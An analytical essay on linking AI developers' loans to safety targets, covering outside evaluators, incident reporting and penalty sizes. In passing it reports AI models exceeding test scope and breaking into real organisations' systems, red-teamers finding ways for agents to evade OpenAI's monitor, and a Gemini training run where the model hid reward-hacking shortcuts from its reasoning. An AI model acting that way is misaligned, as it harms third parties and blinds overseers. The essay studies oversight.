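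The interest rate should depend on whether the evaluation took place, not on whether the verdict was favourable. Otherwise the developer would look for a lenient evaluator. The evaluator may also give no verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its past assessments, records that in February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

Testing can cause harm, because evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the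 intended limits in tests by two outside partners. A contract that required more testing would also need to require secure test conditions.

Security standards are a strong candidate too, since an outsider can check them by trying to break in. In METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), two researchers spent three weeks testing the system that watched OpenAI's internal AI agents and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. When they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. The share of runs that a developer monitors would be a good indicator because it is a simple percentage that an outsider with access to the records can confirm. But OpenAI has since begun monitoring every such run for its most capable models, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). A target of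 100% would therefore require almost nothing new of OpenAI, a problem similar to the one with Chanel's target.

The share of spending that goes to safety is far easier to manipulate. The developer in the previous section spent 300 million dollars on safety and 2 billion on capability research, so safety's share was 13%. It could raise that to 20% by relabeling 160 million dollars of capability research as safety. Some work belongs in both categories. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is helping OpenAI monitor, debug and align its training runs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that this looks a lot like contract work. An accountant could reasonably classify Goodfire's work as either safety research or ordinary engineering.

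Of the possible measures, test scores are the most similar to a carbon figure, but they go out of date quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex got near-perfect scores on Apollo Research's tests of whether a model could sabotage AI research, so a lender can no longer use those tests to tell it from a more dangerous successor. Penalizing high scores would also give developers a reason to test less thoroughly, since a weak test is less likely to reveal a dangerous ability.

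Evaluators' choices can also change a score. When METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR handled the data. METR's estimate of how quickly Anthropic is improving its models is also uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), benchmark scores were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If a loan charged a penalty at 2, neither the lender nor the borrower could prove from these estimates whether the rate had reached that threshold.

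Secret questions would make scores harder to game, because a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AILuminate, a benchmark that keeps sets of questions in reserve, and a method of testing Google's models without letting Google see the questions. Secrecy wouldn't stop a developer from training a model to behave well whenever it seems to be taking a test.

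### Can a score improve while the model behaves worse?

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example from Google. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to take a shortcut that earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. In one training run, Google mistakenly applied its penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well.

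To estimate the effect of this mistake, Google analysed a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on that model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Mentions of shortcuts in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Rose by 26% |
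| Share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that the number rose in proportion to the signs of them, to 1,260. The number of shortcuts it didn't mention would have grown from 112 to about 459. Yet a lender that measured safety by the model's written reasoning would have recorded a 61% improvement and might have given the developer a discount.

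In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less often. The written reasoning still had some value, since the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts even at the end.

A loan tied to those mentions would give managers a financial reason to penalise the model for them. Google uses the result to explain why it doesn't penalise models for what they write in their reasoning, and such a loan would encourage a developer to drop that policy. The same danger applies to any alignment score that a developer can improve by teaching its model to hide the problem.

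### Why not use the developer's own safety framework?

A safety framework already covers the dangers that the developer considers most serious, so lenders wouldn't have to invent an indicator. But the developer can rewrite the framework. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the changes to the company's framework since the previous report. Anthropic updated its thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and changed the dates its risk reports cover, the rules for redacting them and the way reviewers examine them.

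These changes are equivalent to the issuer of a sustainability-linked bond changing the target, the observation date, the disclosure rules and the verification without the bondholders' consent. Anthropic may have had good reasons for every change, and some may have made the framework stricter. But a lender whose interest rate depended on "compliance with the framework" would have had to accept them all, as if the loan had an unlimited recalculation clause.

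The threshold for automated research also shows how much compliance can depend on who reads the evidence. Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, contrasts this with the private version, which gave an estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

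In November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models. A company that discloses such a crossing is doing what its framework requires. If a lender charged more interest because of the crossing, it would penalize the company for disclosing it and give the company a reason to report a result just below the threshold. It would make more sense for the lender to charge more if the company failed to take the precautions that its framework requires after a crossing.

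Lenders could write the version of the framework in force at signing into the contract. This would stop the borrower from lowering the target, but a threshold set in 2026 may be irrelevant by 2029. A framework can also leave out what lenders most want to measure. Cheng noticed that Anthropic's published roadmap of safety goals had none for alignment, the work of making models do what their developers intend. Lenders would therefore do better to require the borrower to report and explain each change to the framework than to use compliance with it as the main indicator.

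### Would a price on incidents discourage reporting?

The number of incidents a developer reports depends on how hard it looks for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up connected them to the internet.

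Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them in July. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely and found nothing else as serious. If each case had raised Anthropic's interest rate, the wider search could only have cost it money.

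A little algebra shows how badly a price on incidents could work. Let *F* be the cost of reporting an incident, *C* the penalty for concealing one that later comes to light, and *q* the chance that it does. Counting only the payments under the loan, reporting is cheaper if

F < qC

On a 500 million dollar loan, raising the interest rate by 25 basis points for one year costs the borrower 1.25 million dollars. If each reported incident cost that much, and a hidden one had a 10% chance of coming to light, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed 12.5 million dollars to make reporting cheaper than hiding. That penalty equals 250 basis points for one year, ten times the usual step-up. If reporting costs nothing, any penalty for hiding an incident makes reporting cheaper.

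The lender should therefore charge the developer for late or missing reports and never for the incidents themselves. The deadline should run from the day the developer discovers the incident, because it could hardly have reported the January case before August. But that gives the developer a reason not to look for incidents, so the contract would also need to require it to search its transcripts, with an outsider choosing some of the ones it searches.

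The UK AI Security Institute was the first to report the Mythos 5 incident. If a loan cost the developer more every time an outsider found an incident first, the developer would have a reason to keep the institute out. The penalty should apply only if the developer knew about the incident and stayed silent, or skipped the search it had agreed to carry out. Even with this limit, reporting could cost the developer money, since lenders could charge more on its next loan after reading about its accidents.

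### Who could check the result?

METR currently has the deepest access of any outside evaluator at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", because much of the evidence about its models is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. The six evaluators have company equipment and desks, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). But Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

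A company can redact much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. To assess how fast Anthropic was improving its models, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusion and tell readers whether that conclusion depended on redacted evidence. A lender would have to decide whether a conclusion without its evidence was enough to change an interest rate.

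It would also have to decide which conclusion counts. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports at least three times in 2026:

- In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".
- In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from models acting against their developer's intentions was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. They found the evidence far too weak to rule out such behaviour.
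- In November, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was low, but thought that the models might have crossed the warning threshold.

Anthropic would have passed all three times on a test of whether METR agreed that the risk was low, but would have failed at least twice if the test had been whether its evidence was good enough.

The October review was also much more limited than the November one. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and under the terms at the time Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. A contract that requires only "a review by METR" could therefore be satisfied by anything from reading one document to spending eleven weeks inside the company.

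OpenAI's arrangements are newer and narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the non-profit laboratory Transluce as the first assessors inside the company. The table draws on that announcement, Mowshowitz's account of the terms, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

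| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine control in training, tests and internal use | Six people for four months; can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or other evidence supports it |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers only that run |
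| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |

These terms are better than OpenAI's older ones. OpenAI can now ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract extracts that required outside testers to get written approval before publishing. As recently as June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

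The assessors' access still falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff.

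Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they have standards to audit against. A lender shouldn't assume that all of these auditors will have deep access, because OpenAI presents its four limited assessments as meeting its commitments under the same agreement, and Mowshowitz thinks that is plausibly true.

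*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those companies' employees. But METR avoids one weakness of second-party opinions, because it took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

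A loan could do little about the friendships, but it could discourage the developer from withdrawing the evaluator's access by raising the interest rate if access ended before the loan matured. That would give the evaluator some protection that a voluntary arrangement doesn't. The contract could also specify how deep an audit must go. AVERI, an auditing organisation founded by OpenAI's former policy research head Miles Brundage, has defined four "AI Assurance Levels", which could serve the same purpose as limited and reasonable assurance for carbon figures.

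### What would a complete term look like?

The draft below is for a five-year, $500 million loan to an AI developer and uses outside evaluation as the indicator. Security standards do equally well on the six tests overall, but outside evaluation is more stable from one model to the next, which matters for a five-year loan.

| Part of the term | Draft |
|---|---|
| Definition | The share of new models that the evaluator examined for at least 30 days before more than 100 employees could use them. A new model is one that scores higher than every earlier model from the borrower on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. |
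| Access | The evaluator gets the same models, training records, monitoring logs, internal messages and staff as the borrower's own safety team. |
| Baseline | The same share for the 12 months before signing, checked by the evaluator. |
| Target | 100% every year. |
| Test date | 31 December each year, with a certificate to lenders by 31 March. |
| Verifier | Lenders choose the evaluator from three organisations named in the contract. The borrower pays a fixed fee in advance. The evaluator can't own the borrower's shares or sell it other services. |
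| Secret evidence | The certificate gives the result and lists any access that the borrower refused. The evidence goes only to an independent expert, who owes a duty of secrecy to the borrower and a duty of honesty to the lenders. The borrower can redact the public report but not the certificate. |
| Consequence | After a miss, the margin rises by 25 basis points for a year, or 1.25 million dollars if the loan is fully drawn. Lenders keep a tenth and an independent safety fund gets the rest. If the borrower repays early after a miss, it still owes that year's increase. |

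The baseline shows whether meeting the target would require anything new. Today it probably would, because Transluce will see only a handful of OpenAI's models and METR's first assessment at the company covers a single training run.

The draft adapts existing practice for handling secret evidence. METR already publishes conclusions without the evidence that Anthropic redacts, and Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under the draft, the full findings would go instead to an expert who also answers to the lenders.

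METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a fixed four-week window. If several borrowers signed similar loans, one evaluator could assess them all over the same period in the same way, which would make their results easier to compare.

The draft's main weakness is relevance, because a developer could give the evaluator everything it asked for, receive an alarming report, release the model anyway and pay no penalty. The term provides outside scrutiny, which makes dangerous conduct harder to hide but doesn't forbid it.

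### How would the borrower's lawyer attack it?

A lawyer would probably start with the definition of a new model. The draft counts even a tiny upgrade as new, so the lawyer could fairly ask for a minimum increase, such as five points on the index. But if the contract compared each model with the one before it, the borrower could release five models, each four points better than the last, and gain 20 points without an evaluation. The contract should therefore compare each model with the last one the evaluator examined. The borrower could also avoid an evaluation by delaying a model's scoring, so an unscored model should count as new.

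The limit of 100 employees also has loopholes. A small team could run thousands of copies of a model as autonomous agents without any employee outside the team using it. The lawyer might also describe months of ordinary use as "testing". A limit on the computing power used to run the model would be harder to evade than a limit on people.

The contract needs a fixed list of records and systems the evaluator can access, with "the same access as the borrower's own safety team" as an addition to the list. The safety team's access is not enough on its own because the borrower controls it. If the borrower restricted that access or closed the team, an evaluator with no other access rights would lose access as well.

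The lawyer would then ask for a right to reject individual evaluators on security grounds. This is reasonable, and OpenAI can reject Transluce's staff on the same grounds. But a borrower could prevent the test by rejecting everyone, so a missing certificate should count as a missed target unless the evaluator was at fault. If the evaluator withdrew for its own reasons, lenders could pick another from the list and extend the deadline.

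Secrecy lets a borrower that fails the evaluation complain that lenders are charging it based on evidence they haven't seen. The independent expert could settle that complaint in private. The borrower can also cite national security to refuse the evaluator a sensitive record. The contract could allow this only if a government had ordered the refusal in writing.

Delay is a less visible way for a borrower to avoid the measure. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for fixing problems before they publish. That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but if the same right applied to the certificate, the borrower could hold it back past the deadline. The delay should cover only the technical details in the public report.

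The lawyer's best objection is that waiting 30 days could sometimes make people less safe, because a current model with a serious flaw may need to be replaced urgently. The contract could allow one emergency release a year, with the evaluation to follow within 30 days. Without the annual limit, the borrower could call every release an emergency.

The lawyer might still advise the borrower to accept the repairs, because ignoring the target would cost the borrower at most $1.25 million a year.

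## Would a higher interest rate change an AI developer's decisions?

The draft loan could cost its borrower at most $1.25 million a year in penalties, which would be negligible for Anthropic. The company had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), or about $1.25 million every ten minutes. A bigger loan would carry a bigger penalty, but Anthropic and OpenAI owe only part of the debt that finances their models. They have raised most of their own money by selling shares, while other companies borrow to buy the chips and buildings.

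### Who owes the debt?

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its initial public offering. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed the offering at $83 a share. It received about $91.6 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares, according to *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (overfeed.news, 2026). Together with the earlier holdings, that makes about $240 billion, minus whatever Anthropic has spent since.

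Anthropic's own borrowing is much smaller. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $2.5B in debt to finance growth investments* (2025) describes its first bank credit line, from seven banks. By autumn 2026 it was about to expand the line to $15 billion, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Ainauten's *Anthropic Finalizing $15 Billion Pre-IPO Credit Facility*. The $15 billion is the most Anthropic could borrow under the line, and a company with this much cash has little need to draw on it.

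The chip company Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion by buying its notes, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic can use the money only to lease chips, and it didn't expect to sell any of the notes before its share offering.

Separate companies owe the rest. One borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In October, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a second leasing company (Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026)).

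| Debt | Amount | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank credit line | Up to $15 billion | Anthropic |
| Notes sold to Broadcom | Up to $42 billion | Anthropic |
| First chip-leasing company | About $35 billion | The leasing company |
| Second chip-leasing company | Up to $63 billion | The leasing company |

On these figures, Anthropic could owe at most $57 billion of the $155 billion, or 37%, and its share today is probably far lower. The senior lenders to the first leasing company also have little reason to study Anthropic's conduct, because their notes carry Broadcom's credit risk rather than Anthropic's, as Forkast points out.

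OpenAI's financing has a similar split. Bank of America gave it a $520 million credit line in July, adding to a $4 billion line from other banks (BNN Bloomberg, *BofA extends first US$520 million loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO*, 2026). Its investor SoftBank borrowed much more, $11.9 billion from around 20 banks, to help fund OpenAI (Business Standard, *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push*, 2026). Data-centre owners borrow separately. Stack, for example, was seeking about $5.9 billion in July (Stanciuc, *Blue Owl’s Stack seeks a $5.9bn loan*, 2026).

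Google and Meta, by contrast, each develop AI inside a large company that sells bonds in its own name. Anthropic and OpenAI may start selling bonds too. Rao (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* that the two companies' bankers want them to win investment-grade credit ratings quickly. Those ratings would make it easier to sell bonds to cautious investors, and a safety clause could then apply to more debt.

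### How large would the step-up have to be?

A developer that cares only about money will adopt a safety measure if skipping it would cost more. If the measure costs *C* a year and the debt with the safety clause is *D*, the break-even step-up is

s = C/D

A step-up of 25 basis points on $10 billion of debt costs the developer $25 million a year. If a safety measure costs $500 million a year, the step-up would have to be 500 basis points (5 percentage points) to match it, which is 20 times the usual size. A step-up of 25 basis points would be enough only if the developer had $200 billion of debt with the clause.

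This assumes that the developer will certainly meet the target if it adopts the measure and certainly miss it otherwise. If the measure only raises the chance of success from 40% to 90%, the step-up has to be twice as large, or 1,000 basis points. A discount for success also adds to the incentive, so a rate that rises by 250 basis points after a miss and falls by 250 after a success gives the same incentive as a 500-basis-point penalty.

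Undrawn money usually doesn't count towards *D*, so a clause in Anthropic's $15 billion credit line would cost the company little or nothing if it never drew on the line.

### What would a six-week delay cost?

Anthropic's chief executive provided a real case in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The main reason was to improve the model's security and alignment. Anthropic didn't say what the delay would cost, but its accounts allow three rough estimates:

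- **Research computing.** Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Six weeks of that is about $2.24 billion.
- **Total revenue.** Six weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate is about $7.8 billion.
- **Extra revenue from the new model.** If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, getting it six weeks late costs about $780 million.

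The table shows the step-up that would match each cost if the higher rate lasted one year. The last column applies if Anthropic has drawn its whole credit line and sold all the Broadcom notes.

| Estimate | Cost | On $10 billion | On $15 billion | On $57 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue | $780 million | 780 basis points | 520 | 137 |
| Research computing | $2.24 billion | 2,240 | 1,490 | 390 |
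| Total revenue | $7.8 billion | 7,800 | 5,200 | 1,370 |

The total revenue figure is far too high, because Anthropic kept selling its existing models. The computing figure is probably also too high, since smaller research projects continued and Anthropic could use the chips for other work. The extra revenue estimate makes the most sense, although the 10% is only an assumption. The true cost could be lower if customers simply bought the new model later, or higher if they went to a competitor. Kahn notes that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

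Even on the lowest estimate, each day of delay costs about $18.6 million. A 25 basis point step-up on $10 billion of debt would add $25 million a year, less than the cost of a day and a half of delay. A penalty that lasted five years would be a stronger deterrent. On $15 billion of debt, it would lower the break-even step-up from 520 basis points to 104, provided the developer didn't repay early. That is high but not absurd, given the 400 basis point difference between two rates in Anthropic's contract with Broadcom. Notes issued under the contract normally pay 9%, but they pay 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

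The break-even also shows that the draft loan's penalty is too small. The loan's 30-day evaluation could overlap with tests the developer would run anyway, but if it delayed a release by just five days, the delay would cost about $93 million, compared with a penalty of $1.25 million.

### Why might a small penalty still matter?

Some safety measures are cheap. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. Even at $500,000 a year per person, that would cost about $265,000, well below the penalty in the draft. A modest step-up could persuade a developer to keep better records or give an evaluator office space, as long as the measure didn't delay a model or reveal something the developer wanted to hide.

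A miss could also cost the developer more than the penalty itself. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects, less often, among customers and in the media. A missed target that an outsider had confirmed would give recruits something definite to ask about. (Amodei has an obvious interest in this argument, since it also justifies Anthropic's strategy of building the technology it warns about.)

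Investors would also see a missed target, and Anthropic will probably need to raise money from them again. It has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing, and must pay $69.8 billion of that in the year to September 2027. If it borrowed $100 billion to help with those bills, and a record of missed safety targets raised the interest rate by 10 basis points, it would pay an extra $100 million a year, four times as much as the step-up on $10 billion. Sustainability-linked debt offers little evidence that lenders charge a borrower more on later debt because it missed a target, but AI lenders might if they thought a careless developer was more likely to have an accident that stopped it from repaying.

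Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's essay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the essay contained other news, but investors don't seem to have treated the delay as a disaster.

A formal miss would also reach Anthropic's board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a trust with no financial stake in the company can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The law also requires the company to balance shareholders' profits against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The directors might therefore take a missed safety target seriously even if the penalty were one dollar. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than a safety body, and notes that the founders and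 employees together can overrule it.

These are mostly arguments for publishing the result, which a developer could do without borrowing. A loan does, however, make it harder to drop the target quietly.

### Why might it fail?

A developer that dislikes a safety clause can usually borrow from someone else. Banks were so eager to lend to SoftBank that its loan grew beyond the planned size. A lender that insisted on the clause alone would lose the business, so the clause would work only if most of the big lenders asked for similar terms. The developer could also accept the clause and later repay the loan to escape it. Anthropic, for example, has enough cash to repay a fully drawn $15 billion credit line many times over.

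The larger problem is the reward for being first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI speeds up its own research. A developer that believes this will compare the interest penalty with the value of the whole company. Tully reports that investors expected that value to be at least $1.8 trillion. If a delay reduced it by 0.1%, shareholders would lose $1.8 billion.

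Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI developers as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would be better off if they all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. If going ahead is worth $2 billion more to a developer than waiting, a $25 million penalty reduces that advantage to $1.975 billion, and the developer still goes ahead. Putting the same clause in every developer's loans would be fairer, but each would still do better by going ahead.

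Yet Anthropic waited without any lender using a higher interest rate to pressure it. Axios reported that OpenAI paused its own training in the summer after its systems broke into Hugging Face. Fear of an accident, pressure from staff or the founders' beliefs can evidently outweigh hundreds of millions of dollars. That makes a $25 million penalty look even less important, though it might matter to a developer that was already almost persuaded to wait.

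Delaying development also doesn't guarantee safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Anthropic's steps welcome but not enough, and argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If that is right, a lender could set the step-up high enough to cover the full cost of the six-week delay and still get very little safety from it.

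### Could lenders threaten more than a higher rate?

The mildest of the stronger options is to stop the developer from drawing more money after it misses a target. The effect depends on how badly the developer needs the money. If it had to replace $10 billion with a loan at an interest rate three percentage points higher, it would pay an extra $300 million a year, as much as with a 300 basis point step-up. If it already had $10 billion in the bank, the block might cost it almost nothing.

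AI companies already accept conditional funding. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Cape Fear Advisors describes an Amazon credit facility that opens in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity. A lender could likewise release each stage of a loan only after an evaluator confirmed that the developer had given it the promised access. The advantage is that the developer must act before it gets the money. This would work best for a younger developer that was short of cash.

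Lenders could go further and treat a missed target as a default, which would let them demand the whole loan back. Sustainability-linked loans usually rule this out, probably because it would suit neither side. A borrower with a 500 million euro loan and a five basis point discount would risk having to repay the whole loan early to save 250,000 euros a year. Lenders want interest from a healthy customer, and a company that misses a carbon target can usually still pay. A default on one loan can also trigger defaults on others. The two sides would therefore dispute every measurement, and a result as close as Repsol's could end in court.

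Some defaults could make a large part of Anthropic's chip lease payments due at once and restrict its use of the Broadcom loan to pay them, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report. The lease commits Anthropic to $125.2 billion over five years. If missing a safety target in a small bank loan could trigger these terms, no sensible borrower would sign the loan. Lenders would also hesitate to declare a default, and the borrower would know it. A sudden demand for cash could even make the developer less safe, by pushing it to cut its safety staff or release a model early to earn money.

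A gentler version would let each investor choose whether to be repaid early. Many corporate bonds already let investors sell them back to the company, often at 101% of the sum borrowed, if someone takes the company over. A safety-linked bond could offer the same right if the developer missed a safety target, so worried investors could get out without anyone declaring a default. But if the bond was trading above the buyback price, nobody would use the right, and missing the target would cost the developer nothing.

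A clause in Anthropic's computing contracts would apply to much more money than one in a loan. A 1% surcharge on the $69.8 billion that Anthropic must pay in the year to September 2027 would come to about $700 million, enough to outweigh the $500 million measure. But a supplier has little reason to charge its largest customer for moving too fast, and Reuters expects Anthropic to become the largest customer of Broadcom's chip design business in 2027.
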